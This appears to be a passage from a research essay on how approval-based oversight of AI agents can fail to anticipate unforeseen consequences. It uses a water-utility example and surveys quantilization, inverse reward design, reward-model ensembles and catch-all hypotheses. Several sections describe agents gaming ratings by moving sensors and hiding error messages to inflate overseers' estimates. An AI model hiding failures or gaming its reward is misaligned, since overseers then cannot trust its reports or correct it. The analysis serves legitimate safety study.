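Experts can widen an overseer's value model simply by knowing things the overseer doesn't. A corrosion engineer will mention corrosion, and a polymer chemist might think of the reaction. The time this takes needn't be an obstacle during training, because the agent can wait for a forecast that would take far too long in everyday use.

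In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to what happens, so the price reflects what the traders jointly expect. The overseer doesn't have to know which experts to ask. Suppose a contract pays out according to the total cost of repairs in a district over the next ten years if the utility adopts Plan B. A chemist who knows about the reaction can bet on a high cost and move the price. The overseer then sees that Plan B is expensive, even if it never learns why. This is an advantage over relying on a critic, who has to put the harm into words.

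The result depends on what the overseer asks, though. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a prediction market in the loan task. The traders might notice that a summary reveals nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing it was rewarding a hack. This could happen even if everyone were honest, because the overseer asked the traders about the reward. In Filan's terms, the overseer foresees the payoff but not how the agent obtains it.

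A contract on total repair costs has the same weakness if repairs depend on recorded leaks, because moving the pressure sensors reduces them and so lowers the costs the market forecasts. A contract on the condition of pipes dug up by an independent inspector would be harder to cheat, but somebody has to decide that the inspector should look at the lining. Contracts that take ten years to pay out also tie up traders' money, so few people may be willing to correct a bad price.

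### Audits that inform the overseer but never score the agent

Nobody can forecast a harm that nobody has conceived of, so someone eventually has to look at what happened. An overseer could do this without basing any action's reward on that action's own outcome. Each year, auditors would inspect the pipes and report to the overseer, who would use the findings when rating new actions.

This preserves MONA's protection within one round of training. But the audit can still change the overseer's ratings next year, so training can again select behavior based on its outcomes.

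Suppose the agent happens to install fewer sensors in one district than elsewhere, and the auditors then find fewer recorded leaks there. The overseer concludes that the layout works well and starts to rate it highly, so the next agent uses it everywhere. No agent planned this or received credit for a later reward. But the overseer has repeated the mistake of approving methods by their track record, so the utility ends up with the same unrecorded outages that ordinary RL would have produced, only more slowly.

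How slowly this selection happens depends on how much information the audits contain. If each annual audit ends in a pass or fail, ten audits can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences of results, and the results can affect the overseer's final standards only through that sequence. Ten years of audits therefore select for good-looking results no more strongly than a single choice of the best of 1,024 standards. This selection is far weaker than training on the results of millions of actions, but not negligible. Monthly audits, or detailed scores that automatically update a model of the overseer's approval, would allow much stronger selection.

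The overseer can reduce the problem with track records by learning causes from an audit and ignoring the overall score. If the overseer learns that the sealant damages the lining, it can add that consequence to its value model, which lowers the rating of every plan that uses the sealant. If it learns only that District 4 had few leaks, it has no reason to raise any rating until somebody can explain why. The problem remains for any harm the auditors miss.

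For that reason, it helps to inspect things that nobody has chosen to measure. If 2% of a city's pipes contain the new sealant, digging up 100 pipes at random gives an 87% chance of finding at least one that does, and an inspector can notice a damaged lining without having predicted it. If the utility picks the pipes after the agent has acted, the agent can't prepare for the inspection.

Audits also take time, and the harm continues until auditors find it, as it did with the solvent in the New England pipes. A utility could limit the harm by first testing a new sealant on one mile of pipe, but if the reaction takes longer than the trial, the damaged mile will look like a success.

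## The case for limiting how hard approval is maximized

Simulations, critics and audits all try to add missing consequences to the overseer's forecast. Some researchers assume instead that the forecast will always leave something out, and want the agent to maximize approval less hard. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote Stuart Russell's warning that a system will often push the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. An agent that doesn't aim for the highest possible rating has less reason to do this, even if nobody knows which variables are missing.

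A simple version, called satisficing, has the agent accept any action whose score passes a threshold. Taylor and colleagues point out a flaw in satisficing that its proponent, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also acknowledges. If a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, which would pass the threshold. Quantilization avoids this by limiting how often the agent takes actions that would be rare in ordinary practice.

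### The quantilizer bound

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designers trust. For the water network, this could be all the maintenance schedules the utility's engineers might write, each with the probability that they would write it. The agent ranks these schedules by the overseer's approval and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the engineers. As $q$ approaches 0, it picks the most approved schedule that an engineer could conceivably write.

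Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probabilities of actions in that fraction by $1/q$ and sets the rest to zero, though an action at the cutoff may get a smaller multiple. So $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every action.

Now let $c(a)$ be the harm of each action that approval leaves out, with $c(a) \ge 0$. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

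$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{E_D[c]}{q}.$$

Nothing in the derivation depends on what the harm is. It could be corrosion or the sealant reaction, and nobody has to name it.

If the engineers' schedules cause an average of 0.2 in uncounted damage and $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most 2. It reaches 2 only if all the damage comes from the most approved tenth of the schedules. If damage is unrelated to approval, it stays at 0.2. The quantilizer's expected damage is thus at most 1.8 more than the engineers', so it is sure to do better than them on average if its approval is more than 1.8 higher than theirs.

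An agent that maximizes approval has no such limit. Suppose the engineers would write a particular schedule once in a million times, and it would do 200,000 in damage. It then adds only 0.2 to their average damage. The quantilizer picks it at most once in 100,000 times, which adds at most 2. If the schedule has the highest rating, the maximizer picks it every time, which adds the full 200,000.

*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. The bound would fail if an agent took some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base distribution does and all the hidden harm came from that action. With every action capped at $1/q$ times its base frequency, an agent does best by taking the highest-rated actions as often as the cap allows, which is what a quantilizer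 does.

Choosing the best of a limited number of candidates gives the same protection as a quantilizer. If an agent draws ten schedules from the base distribution and takes the most approved one, it can't pick any schedule more than ten times as often as the engineers would. If approval is normally distributed, the chosen schedule's approval averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$.

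### Choosing what to trust

Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to set $q$ and to find the correct base distribution. Taylor and colleagues consider the distribution the main problem. A random action from it must be safe, and a random action from, say, its top 1% must be good enough to do the job. For hard jobs these requirements conflict. If only one in 10,000 of the engineers' schedules would stop the leaks, $q$ must be about 1/10,000, and the bound on damage rises from 2 to 2,000.

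The 0.2 is also unknown, because it is the average of the harm that the overseer left out. In practice, then, the bound guarantees only that the quantilizer will do at most ten times as much hidden damage as the engineers already do. That may be reassuring if people have used a method for a century and examined the results. It would have been much less reassuring for the New England water pipes, where solvent-based lining was common practice for over a decade. A quantilizer based on what engineers did in those years would have used it too.

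The choice of base distribution matters a great deal when a quantilizer can delegate. According to MIRI, a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the base distribution makes that a bizarre thing to do. But water utilities hire contractors all the time, and a contract that pays for every mile of restored pressure isn't bizarre. A quantilizer could therefore sign one without limiting how hard the contractor searches for the cheapest method.

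The bound also holds only if all omitted consequences are harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where they can also be benefits. Suppose the engineers' schedules have an average unmodeled value of −0.2, as before, but a schedule can have an unmodeled benefit of up to 5. The lower 90% of schedules could each have that benefit while the top 10% each do 47 in damage, since 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 47 = −0.2. With $q = 0.1$, the possible loss is then 47 instead of 2. If unmodeled benefits and harms have no limit, only imitating the base distribution still gives any guarantee.

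Unmodeled effects in a water network include benefits as well as harms, because careful engineers do a lot of good that nobody counts. If the most approved schedules skip this work, a quantilizer loses the benefits but still causes the harms. Below the correlation threshold described earlier, it does worse on average than the engineers, but better than a maximizer.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three games, they did better at the true task than agents trained to maximize the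 reward, but in the car and pinball games they did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations. Only the hopping quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ clearly did better than imitating all the demonstrations.

Carey's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which overstates the results. The difficulty may be partly due to a lack of data, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

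### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use the KL divergence penalty described earlier more often than quantilizers. The penalty is easy to add to training but sets a weaker limit, because it restricts an average over all actions rather than each action separately.

A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of about 2.30 from the engineers' distribution. Another agent might copy the engineers four-fifths of the time and otherwise use the one-in-a-million schedule that does 200,000 in damage. Its KL divergence would be about 2.26, so it would receive a slightly smaller KL penalty than the quantilizer. But its expected damage would be about 40,000, compared with at most 2 for the quantilizer.

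Farquhar and colleagues raise the same problem in general terms. They argue that distance from the starting policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. They also think it is hard to judge how strong the penalty should be, especially if the overseer can't detect reward hacking when it happens. A developer could see that the maintenance agent is using unusual schedules, but wouldn't know whether the next small departure from the engineers' habits would damage the pipes.

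### Long tasks

The quantilizer bound becomes much weaker when an agent quantilizes every step of a long task separately. Each step can make an action up to $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so $T$ steps can make a sequence of actions up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely. With $q = 0.1$, ten steps and a base expected harm of 0.2, the bound on expected harm is 2 billion.

An invented example shows how the cost can get that high. Ten mains supply a hospital, and each month the agent decides whether to postpone the inspection of one of them. The engineers postpone one inspection in ten. Postponing saves labor, so it always ranks in the top tenth of the engineers' choices by approval. One postponed inspection does no harm because the other nine mains still work, but postponing all ten cuts off the hospital, which costs 2 billion. The engineers postpone all ten in one of every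 ten billion sequences, for an expected cost of 0.2. An agent that quantilizes each step postpones all ten every time, for an expected cost of 2 billion.

The bound is much stronger if harm adds up across steps and each step's damage depends only on that step, as with corrosion in separate pipes but not with the hospital. In such cases, the quantilizer's total damage is at most ten times the engineers' total, however long the task is. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step problems under an assumption of independent costs, and shows that an efficient algorithm can find the resulting policy.

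The designers could also quantilize complete ten-step plans, which restores the original bound of 2, but the selection is then very weak. To get the same guarantee from separate steps, each step would need a $q$ of about 0.79, so the agent would drop only the worst fifth of its options each time. Quantilizing whole plans also fits awkwardly with myopic training, in which the overseer rates one step at a time. The overseer can treat the whole plan as one step, but then has to evaluate ten months of work at once.

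### Inverse reward design

Quantilization limits every choice equally, including choices in familiar situations where the overseer's judgment is probably sound. A more selective agent would work out where the reward is reliable and take precautions elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind.

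In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly. She expects the terrain to be grass and dirt, and gives Rob a reward that favors dirt paths. Rob then comes across lava, which she never thought of. If Rob optimizes the reward exactly as written, the robot may drive into the lava.

Inverse reward design has Rob consider many possible true rewards and ask how likely Alice would have been to write the stated reward if each were correct. It assumes that

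$$P(\text{stated reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \;\propto\; \exp\bigl(\beta \times V\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the true value of the behavior that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training environment contains no lava. A true reward with a heavy penalty for lava and one with no penalty therefore give the same $V$, and Alice's reward can't distinguish them. Rob remains as uncertain about lava as he was before reading it.

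Uncertainty alone doesn't keep Rob out of the lava. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, its average value is 0, and a robot that maximizes the average drives through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have Rob judge each step by the worst of the plausible rewards, here −10. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a paper on a later version of the method, describes such policies as avoiding actions whose rewards vary a lot across the possibilities.

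The worst case needs a reference point because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several and got the best results by comparing each path with the average terrain of the training environment, so that Rob favors familiar terrain when he is unsure.

In a harder test, Rob had no lava sensor, just 50 numbers describing the appearance of each square. The designers trained a reward predictor on samples of dirt, grass and target squares. Lava made up 5% of the test map, and Rob still avoided it, because a reward that would penalize such squares was as plausible as the stated one. But the method did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it labeled some lava squares as targets before Rob could check whether they were unusual.

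This is promising for the sealant. Just as Rob doesn't need to know that lava burns, a maintenance agent wouldn't need to know about the reaction. It would only have to notice that the overseer's ratings came from experience with other materials. But if its data lists every sealed pipe as "sealed", the new sealant looks familiar and the agent has no reason for caution, much like Rob with the classifier.

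The method helps less with corrosion, even though every engineer knows about it. The method assumes that the stated reward leads to good behavior in the training environment. If crews often skipped the coating there, and the overseer counted only one year of costs, the agent would take the high ratings as evidence that skipping the coating is fine.

Caution about novelty can also make an agent miss good outcomes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Rob would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be important. They add that the method can't be expected to work unless the set of possible rewards includes something close to the true one. Their model of Alice's mistakes is also simple, and they leave systematically biased errors to future work. A utility that always ignores everything after the first year has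 this kind of bias.

### Several overseers

An agent can also get a range of possible rewards by consulting several overseers or reward models (models trained to predict human ratings). It can then judge each action pessimistically, by its lowest rating. Suppose three overseers rate the water utility's plans as follows.

| Plan | Overseer 1 | Overseer 2 | Overseer 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
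| Plan A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Plan B, skipping the coating (only overseer 3 counts corrosion) | 95 | 95 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| Plan B, using the sealant (nobody knows of the reaction) | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Averaging the overseers' ratings doesn't stop the skipped coating, because two uninformed overseers outweigh the informed one. Using the lowest rating does stop it. Neither rule helps with the sealant, because the overseers agree and are all wrong.

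This happens with real reward models too. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested groups of reward models (ensembles), both for training language models and for choosing among finished answers. A language model trained to score well on one reward model didn't necessarily score well on another, even if both had learned from the same data. Ensembles reduced this problem, and those whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But even these more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar errors.

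An agent can treat disagreement as a sign that an overseer may be missing something, but it can't infer from agreement that nothing is missing. Later work has not removed this limit. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model merged from several specialist components, surveys ways to make ensembles more diverse and to reduce the computation they need, for example by sharing most of one network. It warns that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases. More diversity would help with corrosion if one member had learned from ten-year maintenance records, but to help with the sealant, a member would need data that reflects a reaction nobody has observed.

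Pessimism also favors plans that everyone understands equally well. If one overseer is nervous about anything new, judging plans by their lowest rating gives that overseer a veto, and the utility may never adopt a better pipe material.

### Limits on the action itself

Designers can also limit what the agent is allowed to do, regardless of how highly the overseer rates it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but safely smaller than a step that could cause unacceptable harm by itself. They warn that this could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman agents, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Small steps take more time because the overseer has to rate more of them. They can also rule out good plans. Replacing a pumping station may require twenty changes that are useless until the last one is made,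 and an overseer who sees one valve at a time may not approve the first.

Restricting the agent to low-risk actions is also sensible. Farquhar and colleagues mention preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting files. They think such rules work in well-understood environments, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to reach a given result. Elsewhere there are usually many ways to reach the same result, and blocking them all is hard. For instance, an agent that can't delete a file might overwrite it.

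The file rule works because it keeps an action reversible. A water utility could similarly leave an old main in place for five years after installing a new one. That costs money and takes up space, and it protects the utility only if somebody notices the problem within those five years. Reversibility also depends on which effects the overseer counts, because a crew can dig up a pipe with the wrong sealant after people have already drunk the contaminated water.

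Fixing an agent's behavior after a failure requires even more. According to Farquhar and colleagues, someone has to notice that the behavior is bad, design a fix that doesn't break the agent, be able to switch the agent off and replace it, and do all this before serious damage occurs. These assumptions are reasonable for the systems Farquhar and colleagues had in mind in 2025, but the researchers doubt they will always hold.

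Another idea is to penalize an agent for its overall effect on the world, compared with doing nothing. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal that summarizes the world in a few key features and measures how much the agent's policy changes them. These features can leave out the same consequences that the overseer does not model, although they could also come from the agent's own model of the world. The penalty can also count intended benefits as impact, so an agent that builds a house might lower its impact score by preventing the owner from moving in.

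Finally, an overseer can refuse to approve any plan it can't explain. This blocks opaque hacks, but also good moves the overseer can't follow, like AlphaGo's move 37. Taylor and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Christiano that could make the rule less restrictive. The agent would produce a report with every action, and training would reward it for making the report informative, even when this lowers the action's rating. An agent that writes stories might list the works it borrowed from, so the overseer can check for plagiarism.

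It is hard to decide what the report should contain. Taylor and colleagues point out that if the agent can also commit an offence that nobody considered, it is unclear what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal it. For example, a maintenance agent could accurately report the labor, materials and expected outages for every job without mentioning how the sealant affects the lining.

### Harmless steps that add up

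Limiting the damage from each step doesn't limit the total. Suppose the overseer blocks any step that could do more than 1 unit of damage, and the agent seals 1,000 pipes, one per step. If the reaction does 0.03 units of damage to each pipe, every step is far below the limit, but the total is 30 units, as much as Plan B's omitted loss. Making the steps smaller wouldn't reduce that total.

If the overseer's errors were instead independent, averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 0.03, they would mostly cancel out, and the total error over 1,000 pipes would have a standard deviation of about 0.95.

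Harmless steps can also combine to cause harm that none of them causes alone, as with the hospital's ten mains. Similarly, steps that are easy to reverse individually can be hard to reverse together. A crew might restore one disconnected backup valve in a day, but if the agent has disconnected 1,000, the crew would need almost three years to restore them all.

An overseer can deal with some of this by limiting totals as well as individual steps. If a utility allows new sealants in no more than 2% of its pipes for the first ten years, a reaction that damages each pipe separately can do at most 2% of the harm it would do across the whole network. The utility can set this limit without knowing about the reaction. If the sealant turns out to be safe, the utility has given up 98% of the possible savings for ten years. Someone also has to decide what counts toward the total, because an agent could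 use fifty brands of sealant that all contain the same solvent, stay within a 2% limit for each brand, and cover the entire network.

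## Whether an overseer can allow for consequences it has not thought of

If a new sealant turns out to be safe, a 2% cap on new sealants loses a utility nearly all of the savings. The utility could do without the cap if its overseer gave lower ratings to plans that probably have consequences it hasn't thought of. Much of the disagreement about approval depends on whether an overseer can do this. If it can, approval can be fixed by changing how the overseer rates plans, and if not, somebody has to limit the agent from outside.

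A useful approval rule has to compare plans by how much the overseer is likely to be missing in each. The simplest rule, approving only actions the overseer understands, would forbid everything if applied strictly. As a commenter pointed out in the online discussion with Christiano about reward design, any action may have many consequences that people understand, and nobody can rule out further ones that they don't. Even Plan A, the schedule with the protective coating, could have some slow effect that no engineer knows about. If the overseer had to understand only the main effects, the rule would approve the sealant.

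### Gaps the overseer knows about

An overseer that can't see part of what an agent does can still have beliefs about it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two runs of a task, but sees only some of what happened in each, such as a log file. From the observations $o$, the person forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which run $s$ produced them, and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a run and $o(s)$ is what the person sees of it, training learns to reward

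$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

An agent that maximizes this reward makes its runs look as good as possible. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting behavior isn't truly optimal, and no truly optimal behavior would look equally good, the agent must be doing at least one of two things. It may make the person overestimate its work more than optimal behavior would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice true value to keep the person from underestimating its work, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

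In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. When the log doesn't mention a package, the person rating the agent can't tell whether it skipped the package or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the person thinks a silent log means a hidden failure with probability $p$, they rate it $-6p$. Hiding a failure then gets a higher rating than admitting it unless $p$ is at least 5/6, so a trusting person teaches the agent to hide failures. In Lang and colleagues' own version, the trained agents switched from hiding errors to honest logging exactly where theory predicted.

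Suspicion also has a downside. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A person who suspects that the agent skipped the work teaches it to print long logs that the person doesn't want to read.

Given an accurate model of the person's beliefs, a training process can infer the person's values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases where the usual method failed. The correction found the best behavior in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that small errors about the person's beliefs lead to only small errors about the person's values, provided the ratings contain enough information to identify those values.

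The ratings don't always contain enough. Suppose $G'$ is a change in the values of runs that averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes:

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G'(s) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o.$$

Adding $G'$ to the true values changes none of the ratings, so the training process can't detect whether it has been added. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The ratings show only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

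This is fairly encouraging for corrosion. An overseer that sees only the first year's records can still give some probability to leaks in later years, and its ratings then reflect how bad it thinks leaks are. But in the sealant case, the overseer gives zero probability to every future in which the sealant damages the lining. Any value for that damage then satisfies the equation above, and the ratings would be the same whether the reaction was harmless or disastrous, so correcting for the overseer's beliefs can't help.

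The correction also scores complete runs, including the parts the person didn't see. An agent trained on it would get outcome feedback again, unless the designers applied the correction only to forecasts.

### Possibilities the overseer has no concept of

An overseer that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete can add a catch-all hypothesis that something else will happen, without specifying what. It might give this hypothesis a probability of 3% and lower the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 100%.

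Philosophers disagree about what a catch-all hypothesis can mean. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can think about all the possibilities missing from their list, because doing so would require some grasp of the complete set. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever a person suspects they have left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the usual objection to catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesian reasoning can accommodate new ideas. An overseer needs only the modest version, so it can use one without resolving this disagreement.

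Awareness growth occurs when someone starts to consider a possibility they couldn't previously have factored into a decision. Steele and Stefánsson use the term for absent-mindedness as well as missing concepts, so it covers both an overseer that forgot about corrosion and one that has never conceived of the sealant reaction. They distinguish growth by expansion, which adds a new possibility, from growth by refinement, which splits an existing one into more specific possibilities. If an overseer expected a sealed pipe either to hold or to crack in a frost, its awareness grows by expansion when it learns that the sealant can eat through the pipe. It grows by refinement when "the pipe holds" splits into "the pipe holds and the water stays clean" and "the pipe holds and solvent gets into the water".

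A catch-all does not cover unforeseen differences within an outcome already on the overseer's list. The overseer was right that the pipe would hold, so nothing outside its list happened. To allow for solvent in the water, it would have had to assign a lower value to the pipe holding.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for changing probabilities after discovering a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones gain their probability in proportion. Reverse Bayesianism takes probability from the old possibilities in proportion and gives it to the new one. Suppose an overseer gave 80% to the pipe holding and 20% to a frost crack, and now gives 10% to the reaction. The old possibilities drop to 72% and 18%, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 1.

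Real discoveries can change such ratios. An engineer who learns that the manufacturer overlooked a chemical reaction may also start to doubt the company's claims about frost. Steele and Stefánsson argue that there are no general norms for revising beliefs when awareness grows. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend reverse Bayesianism to discoveries that also rule out possibilities a person had taken seriously.

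But the rule doesn't determine the 10%, and it applies only once somebody has discovered the reaction. By then the utility may have sealed hundreds of miles of pipe.

One of Karni and Vierø's historical examples suggests how the overseer could make some allowance earlier. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about yellow fever and the bowls, but not about the connection. Similarly, the overseer knows about leaks and the sealant. It can ask how often pipes with a new treatment leak, without having to name the cause. This doesn't work for harms that nobody has ever seen, because they don't appear in any statistics.

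### When a catch-all changes the choice

Suppose the overseer thinks that every plan has a 3% chance of an unlisted disaster, which it values at -400. It therefore lowers every rating by 12. Plan A drops from 80 to 68 and Plan B from 95 to 83, so the agent still picks Plan B. A larger probability or a worse disaster would not change this as long as both plans get the same deduction, because the agent picks the plan with the higher rating.

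Steele and Stefánsson show how a catch-all can change a decision, using the example of solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker who maximizes expected utility might prefer this to doing nothing in every scenario she can describe, yet decide against it because she expects the scenarios she can't describe to be much worse if she goes ahead. Karni and Vierø (2014) provide formal foundations for such a person, who has beliefs about the chance of discovering unknown consequences and assigns a utility to consequences she can't describe.

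So the overseer can rationally deduct more from Plan B than from Plan A, but it needs a reason for the difference, and its existing ratings can't provide one. In the correlation calculation, the best estimate of an action's true value is $(1 + rs)$ times its approval. With $r = -0.2$ and $s = 3$, the overseer should multiply every rating by 0.4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. (If $rs$ is below −1, the ranking reverses, so the overseer should prefer the actions it rates lowest.) To improve on this uniform scaling, the overseer needs information that distinguishes between plans with the same approval.

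Even a weak sign could be very valuable. Suppose each action has a warning score $n$, on the same scale as approval and unrelated to it, whose correlation with unmodeled value is −0.3. If everything is jointly normal, the best estimate of true value becomes

$$(1 + rs)\,x - 0.3\,s\,n = 0.4x - 0.9n.$$

Choosing the best of 10 actions by this estimate gives an average true value of 1.52, compared with 0.62 for choosing by approval alone. But if the warning score is actually unrelated to unmodeled value, using the formula gives an average of only 0.25.

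### Novelty as a warning sign

Steele and Stefánsson propose novelty and complexity as signs that a person may be missing something. People can learn from past surprises which situations tend to produce them. For example, when early industrialists adopted new methods of manufacturing and transport, they had no idea that these would change the climate. The proposal is plausible, but it rests on argument and a few historical examples, and large surprises are easier to remember than small ones.

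An overseer with good records could use a job's novelty to estimate the chance of a serious consequence it has not thought of. Suppose a utility's archive covers 200 jobs with new materials and 800 with familiar ones. Twelve of the jobs with new materials (6%) and eight of the jobs with familiar ones (1%) led to a serious consequence that nobody had listed.

| Average cost of a surprise | Plan A, familiar materials | Plan B, new sealant | Agent's choice |
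|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 80 − 2.5 = 77.5 | 95 − 15 = 80 | Plan B |
| 400 | 80 − 4 = 76 | 95 − 24 = 71 | Plan A |

The choice changes when the average cost passes 300. With only twelve surprises from new materials, a single one can push the average past that point. If one of them had cost 1,800 more, the average would have been 400 instead of 250. The archive also leaves out surprises that nobody has noticed yet. If new materials take a long time to fail, their true rate is above 6%.

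A discount for novelty does little to guard against the harms of familiar practices. Bowls of water were not new. After dozens of New England towns had installed pipes with the solvent-based lining, another mile of it would have looked routine. Skipping a protective coating isn't new either, so the discount would do nothing to prevent corrosion.

Unfamiliar plans can also turn out well. Steele and Stefánsson describe how Australia released a moth in the 1920s to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In their simplified version, the decision-maker never considers that the moth might become a pest itself. The moth eradicated the cactus, although some other biological pest controls in Australia ended badly. An overseer that discounted novel plans heavily enough would have rejected all of them, including the moth.

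The overseer also has to decide what counts as new. If the data lists a new sealant under the same heading as the old ones, the new one gets no special treatment, as with inverse reward design.

Finally, the discount becomes part of the rating that the agent maximizes. An agent that searches ten thousand schedules will favor those that save labor and look familiar. Some of these may cause harm through an unusual combination of ordinary materials, which would not show up in a score based on single materials. Novelty may therefore predict surprises poorly among the plans the agent chooses, even if it predicts them well among the plans engineers normally write.

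### Principals who know less than their agents

Economists study a similar relationship, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent with interests of its own, and they have many models of how much the principal loses by delegating. But most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they provide no evidence that unforeseen actions are harmless. The assumption is easy to remove, but the basic result is unsurprising, since a principal who pays for an outcome without knowing about a harmful way to produce it may end up paying for the harm. A model that assumes this ignorance can't answer the difficult question of whether real principals are ignorant in this way.

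Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, obtain a less obvious result by letting the agent decide which actions the principal learns about. In their model, the agent first reveals some of the available actions, and the principal then lists the ones she permits. The agent then learns the circumstances and picks an action from the list. Actions lie on a scale, and the agent always prefers a higher one than the principal does, as a contractor might always want a bigger repair job than the utility needs.

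Under the paper's main assumptions, a principal who knew about every action would let the agent choose freely up to some cap. If she doesn't know about the action at the cap, the agent does best to hide that action and similar ones, and to reveal the more extreme actions on either side.

For example, suppose job sizes run from 0 to 1. The contractor's ideal size is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the utility's ideal is always 0.2 smaller. A fully informed utility would set a cap of 0.6. If the utility doesn't know about any jobs near that size, the contractor reveals only the jobs up to about 0.43 and from about 0.77 upward. The utility permits everything up to 0.43 and the job of size 0.77, because 0.43 would be far too small if the pipes were in bad condition. If each side's loss is the squared distance from its ideal, the utility's expected loss is about 24% higher than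 with full information, and the contractor's is about two-thirds lower.

Auster and Pavoni also report survey data from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors said they had fewer products to choose from and perceived those products as more extreme. The model predicts this, although advisers might have other reasons to offer these investors fewer products.

If the principal can describe every action and is only unsure which ones are available, she would instead permit all actions up to some cap, including intermediate ones the agent never mentioned. The agent might still get her to raise the cap by leaving her unsure, but he can't exploit actions missing from her list. Knowing that an action may be available protects her even before she finds out whether it is, much as knowing that a log is incomplete protects the person reading it.

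Auster and Pavoni's model also implies that the principal should list the actions she permits instead of those she forbids. If she lists only forbidden actions, the agent is free to take any action she hasn't heard of, so he has no reason to tell her about it.

She can also add a clause that lets the agent propose further actions once he knows the circumstances. If her knowledge stays the same, this benefits her under the paper's main assumptions, because the agent can fill gaps in the list. But the clause gives him a reason to reveal less at the start. In the contractor example, the utility benefits overall only if it already knows about a job size within about 0.24 of the cap.

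Approving an agent's actions one at a time resembles this clause. When the agent proposes an action, the overseer can't wonder why the agent didn't propose an alternative the overseer has never heard of. Myopic training offers some protection, because hiding options now to have more freedom later takes more than one step. That protection disappears if the agent presents a set of options and recommends one in the same step.

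Auster and Pavoni's model applies less well to omitted consequences, because its principal fully understands an action as soon as she hears about it. The overseer in the sealant case has heard about the sealant but not the reaction, so it would probably put the sealant on the list. The agent may not know about the reaction either, in which case it can't reveal it. A list of permitted actions protects the overseer against actions it hasn't thought of, but not against the unforeseen effects of actions on the list. To guard against those effects, the overseer still needs a critic who can name them or an estimate of which plans are likely to have them.

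### Testing whether people can predict surprises

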